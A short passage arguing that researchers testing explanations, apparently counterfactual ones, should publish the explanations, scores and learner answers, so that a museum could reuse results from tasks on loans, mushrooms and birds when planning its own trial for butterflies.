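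Trials on different tasks are also more useful together if researchers publish the explanations, their scores and each learner's answers. A museum could then check whether closer counterfactuals had taught people better about loans, mushrooms and birds before choosing which explanations to try for butterflies. It would still need its own test, but it could start with fewer candidates and better estimate how many visitors to recruit.
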